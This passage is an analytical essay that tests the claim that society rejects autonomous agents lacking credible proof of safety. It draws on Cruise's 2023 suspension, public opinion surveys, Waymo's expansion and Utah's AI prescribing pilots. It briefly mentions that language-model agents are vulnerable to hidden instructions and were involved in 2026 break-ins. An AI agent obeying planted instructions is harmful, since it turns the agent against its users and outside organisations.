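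Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, clearing the lane resembles a `restore` constraint, which should rank below a `dont-disturb` constraint against injuring anyone. But that ranking would have helped only if the car had detected the person underneath it.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to the order, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and the company didn't mention that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds for suspension that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

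The suspension supports the prediction, but Cruise had lost soundness and credibility at the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more. The rejection was also narrow, since Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver and Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city.

Cruise's later closure is weaker evidence of rejection. GM's executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024), but the company stopped funding them in December 2024. GM (2024) blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The suspension probably made it harder for Cruise to catch up, but the growing competition shows that society had not rejected robotaxis.

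California also cited safety when it barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, but this rejection too was limited, because the cars could still drive on city streets.

### What people tell pollsters

Public surveys suggest broader resistance. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how they would feel about riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

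Like Americans, many people in other countries are uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that an average of 57% of adults across 29 countries would be uncomfortable in one. Differences between countries accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was among people in the same country. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, the British were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

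But people who are uncomfortable in a self-driving car don't necessarily want it off the road. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that people in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars in the city if a human driver stayed behind the wheel.

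The most detailed evidence on what people want comes from Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, which reports a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Three in four think communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and just as many want to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want these things as people who hadn't. This supports a weaker version of the prediction, in which people want oversight of autonomous agents but don't necessarily refuse to use them without it.

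People might accept an agent that nobody has shown to be safe if they know who will answer for any harm it causes, so accountability may partly replace evidence of safety. Etzioni later emphasised the law, arguing that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse illegal behaviour in an article reprinted by The Community Voice as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Some opposition has little to do with safety. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that job losses are the greatest fear the British have about driverless cars. Proof of safety wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to taxi drivers losing their jobs. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe that they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

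### Robotaxis and AI agents keep spreading

Robotaxis have spread despite this unease. In September 2026 Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo offers its most frequent riders a $29.99 monthly subscription that gives them priority when they request a car (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

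A company can grow like this while most people stay uncomfortable, because it doesn't need most people as customers. The 7% of American adults who would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car amount to nearly 19 million people.

Waymo has grown although nobody has proved that its cars are safe, which is evidence against the idea that society will reject any agent without a proof of safety. Its growth is weaker evidence against the prediction that society will reject agents without a credible means of showing they are safe. Waymo publishes a crash record that outsiders have partly checked, and a passenger could reasonably regard that record as a credible means.

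AI agents built on language models fit the prediction less well. Their vulnerability to hidden instructions and the break-ins of 2026 are public knowledge, yet people still let these agents read their email, write their software and operate their computers. The White House also wants the American military to adopt AI faster.

Defenders of the prediction could answer that users trust the developers' safeguards or don't know about the failures. Ignorance of the failures is plausible for someone who uses an agent to sort email, but less plausible for software companies and governments, whose security staff follow this research.

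Trading programs have been in use longer, and traders kept using them after the flash crash and Knight Capital's losses. Limits and kill switches may have restored confidence in the programs, though nobody has shown that these controls would prevent another flash crash.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah took a middle course between rejecting and accepting autonomous agents in October 2026, when it let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Nolla Health, which runs the system, calls this a first for the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by physicians.

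Using the rule of three, the last column of the table gives the highest rate of harmful errors consistent with having observed none by the end of each stage.

| Patients | What a physician does | Error rate still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

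Even after 100 patients without an error, the error rate could therefore still be one prescription in 33. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which rarely does serious harm, but not for a drug that could kill someone. The figures also hold only if the physician notices every error. From the 101st patient onwards, the physician may not find an error until after the patient has started treatment.

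Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers would sample about 10% at random. With a 10% sample, a single error has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. If the AI makes the same mistake 22 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated faults, but it gives any particular patient little protection.

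In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state approved Nolla's pilot less than six months later.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for twelve months but states that this is not an endorsement or approval of the AI. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws it doesn't waive. The department presents such agreements as a way to gather evidence about how AI works in practice.

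Weld and Etzioni wanted researchers to have a credible way to make agents safe before releasing them. In Utah's pilot, physicians provide that safeguard for the first patients, and the AI's own record is supposed to gradually replace them. The pilot supports the prediction that society will reject agents that cannot be shown safe, because the state did not allow the AI to start without supervision. But the state fixed the numbers 100 and 500 in advance, and they are too small to rule out rare but serious errors.

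### Habit, accidents and lack of choice

People may accept autonomous agents because they find them useful and get used to them, whether or not anyone has shown that the agents are safe. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala similarly found that 72% of past riders were at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that drivers who used driver-assistance features were 68% more likely to trust partly automated cars.

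These gaps don't show that riding changes people's minds, because people who already felt comfortable were more likely to try it. In the Pew survey, 5% of adults had taken a ride and 40% of those felt comfortable, so comfortable riders made up 2% of all adults. Another 5% or so felt comfortable but had never ridden. The same figures would arise without anyone changing their mind if 30% of comfortable people and 3% of everyone else had taken a ride. A survey of the same people before and after their first ride could show whether riding changed their minds.

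Society might also reject autonomous agents because of visible accidents rather than a lack of evidence that they are safe. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that 73% of Americans surveyed by the motoring organisation AAA in 2018, after several crashes including Uber's in Tempe, were afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle. In later AAA surveys, the share who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, then rose to 13% in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The fall is consistent with a reaction to the Cruise accident, but it may have begun earlier, since the two figures are two years apart. The rise is barely larger than chance could produce in a survey of 888 people. Puma notes in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that about six in ten drivers were still afraid in 2025.

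If this explanation is right, the public will be much better at rejecting agents whose failures are caught on camera than agents that fail unnoticed. When an email assistant leaves a deadline out of its summary, there is no footage for the news to show, and the user may never find out why they weren't told about the deadline.

Many people exposed to autonomous agents have no choice about it. Pedestrians and cyclists don't choose to share the street with robotaxis, and Batur and Pendyala found that only 22% of Americans would be comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car. San Francisco had asked state regulators to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before expanding there, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the decision was the state's, and it allowed the expansion. The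 number of rides therefore shows how far customers accept robotaxis, not how far the city does. Civilians near an autonomous weapon have even less say, and some people would reject such weapons even if they never made a mistake.

### What would count against the claim

Weld and Etzioni's prediction is hard to refute because they don't define "society", "reject" or "credible" and set no deadline. If an agent becomes widely used, a defender of the prediction can say that the agent's safeguards must have been credible, or that society will reject it later.

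A fair test of the prediction that society will reject autonomous agents that cannot be shown safe would define its terms in advance. Credible evidence of safety could be evidence that existed before release and that someone independent of the developer had checked. Rejection could mean that, within five years of a serious failure becoming public, most users stop using the agent or the authorities withdraw permission for it. The prediction would be false if an agent without such evidence stayed in wide use for those five years. People would also have to know about the harm, have a practical alternative and be able to stop the agent, since otherwise its continued use might only show that they were ignorant or powerless.

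Language-model agents may meet these conditions within a few years, but they don't yet. Their most serious known failures are recent, and the break-ins of 2026 harmed outside organisations rather than the agents' users. An agent that seriously harmed many of its own users would provide a stronger test. If those users abandoned it and returned only after an independent body had checked the repair, that would support the prediction far better than surveys of people who have never used an agent.
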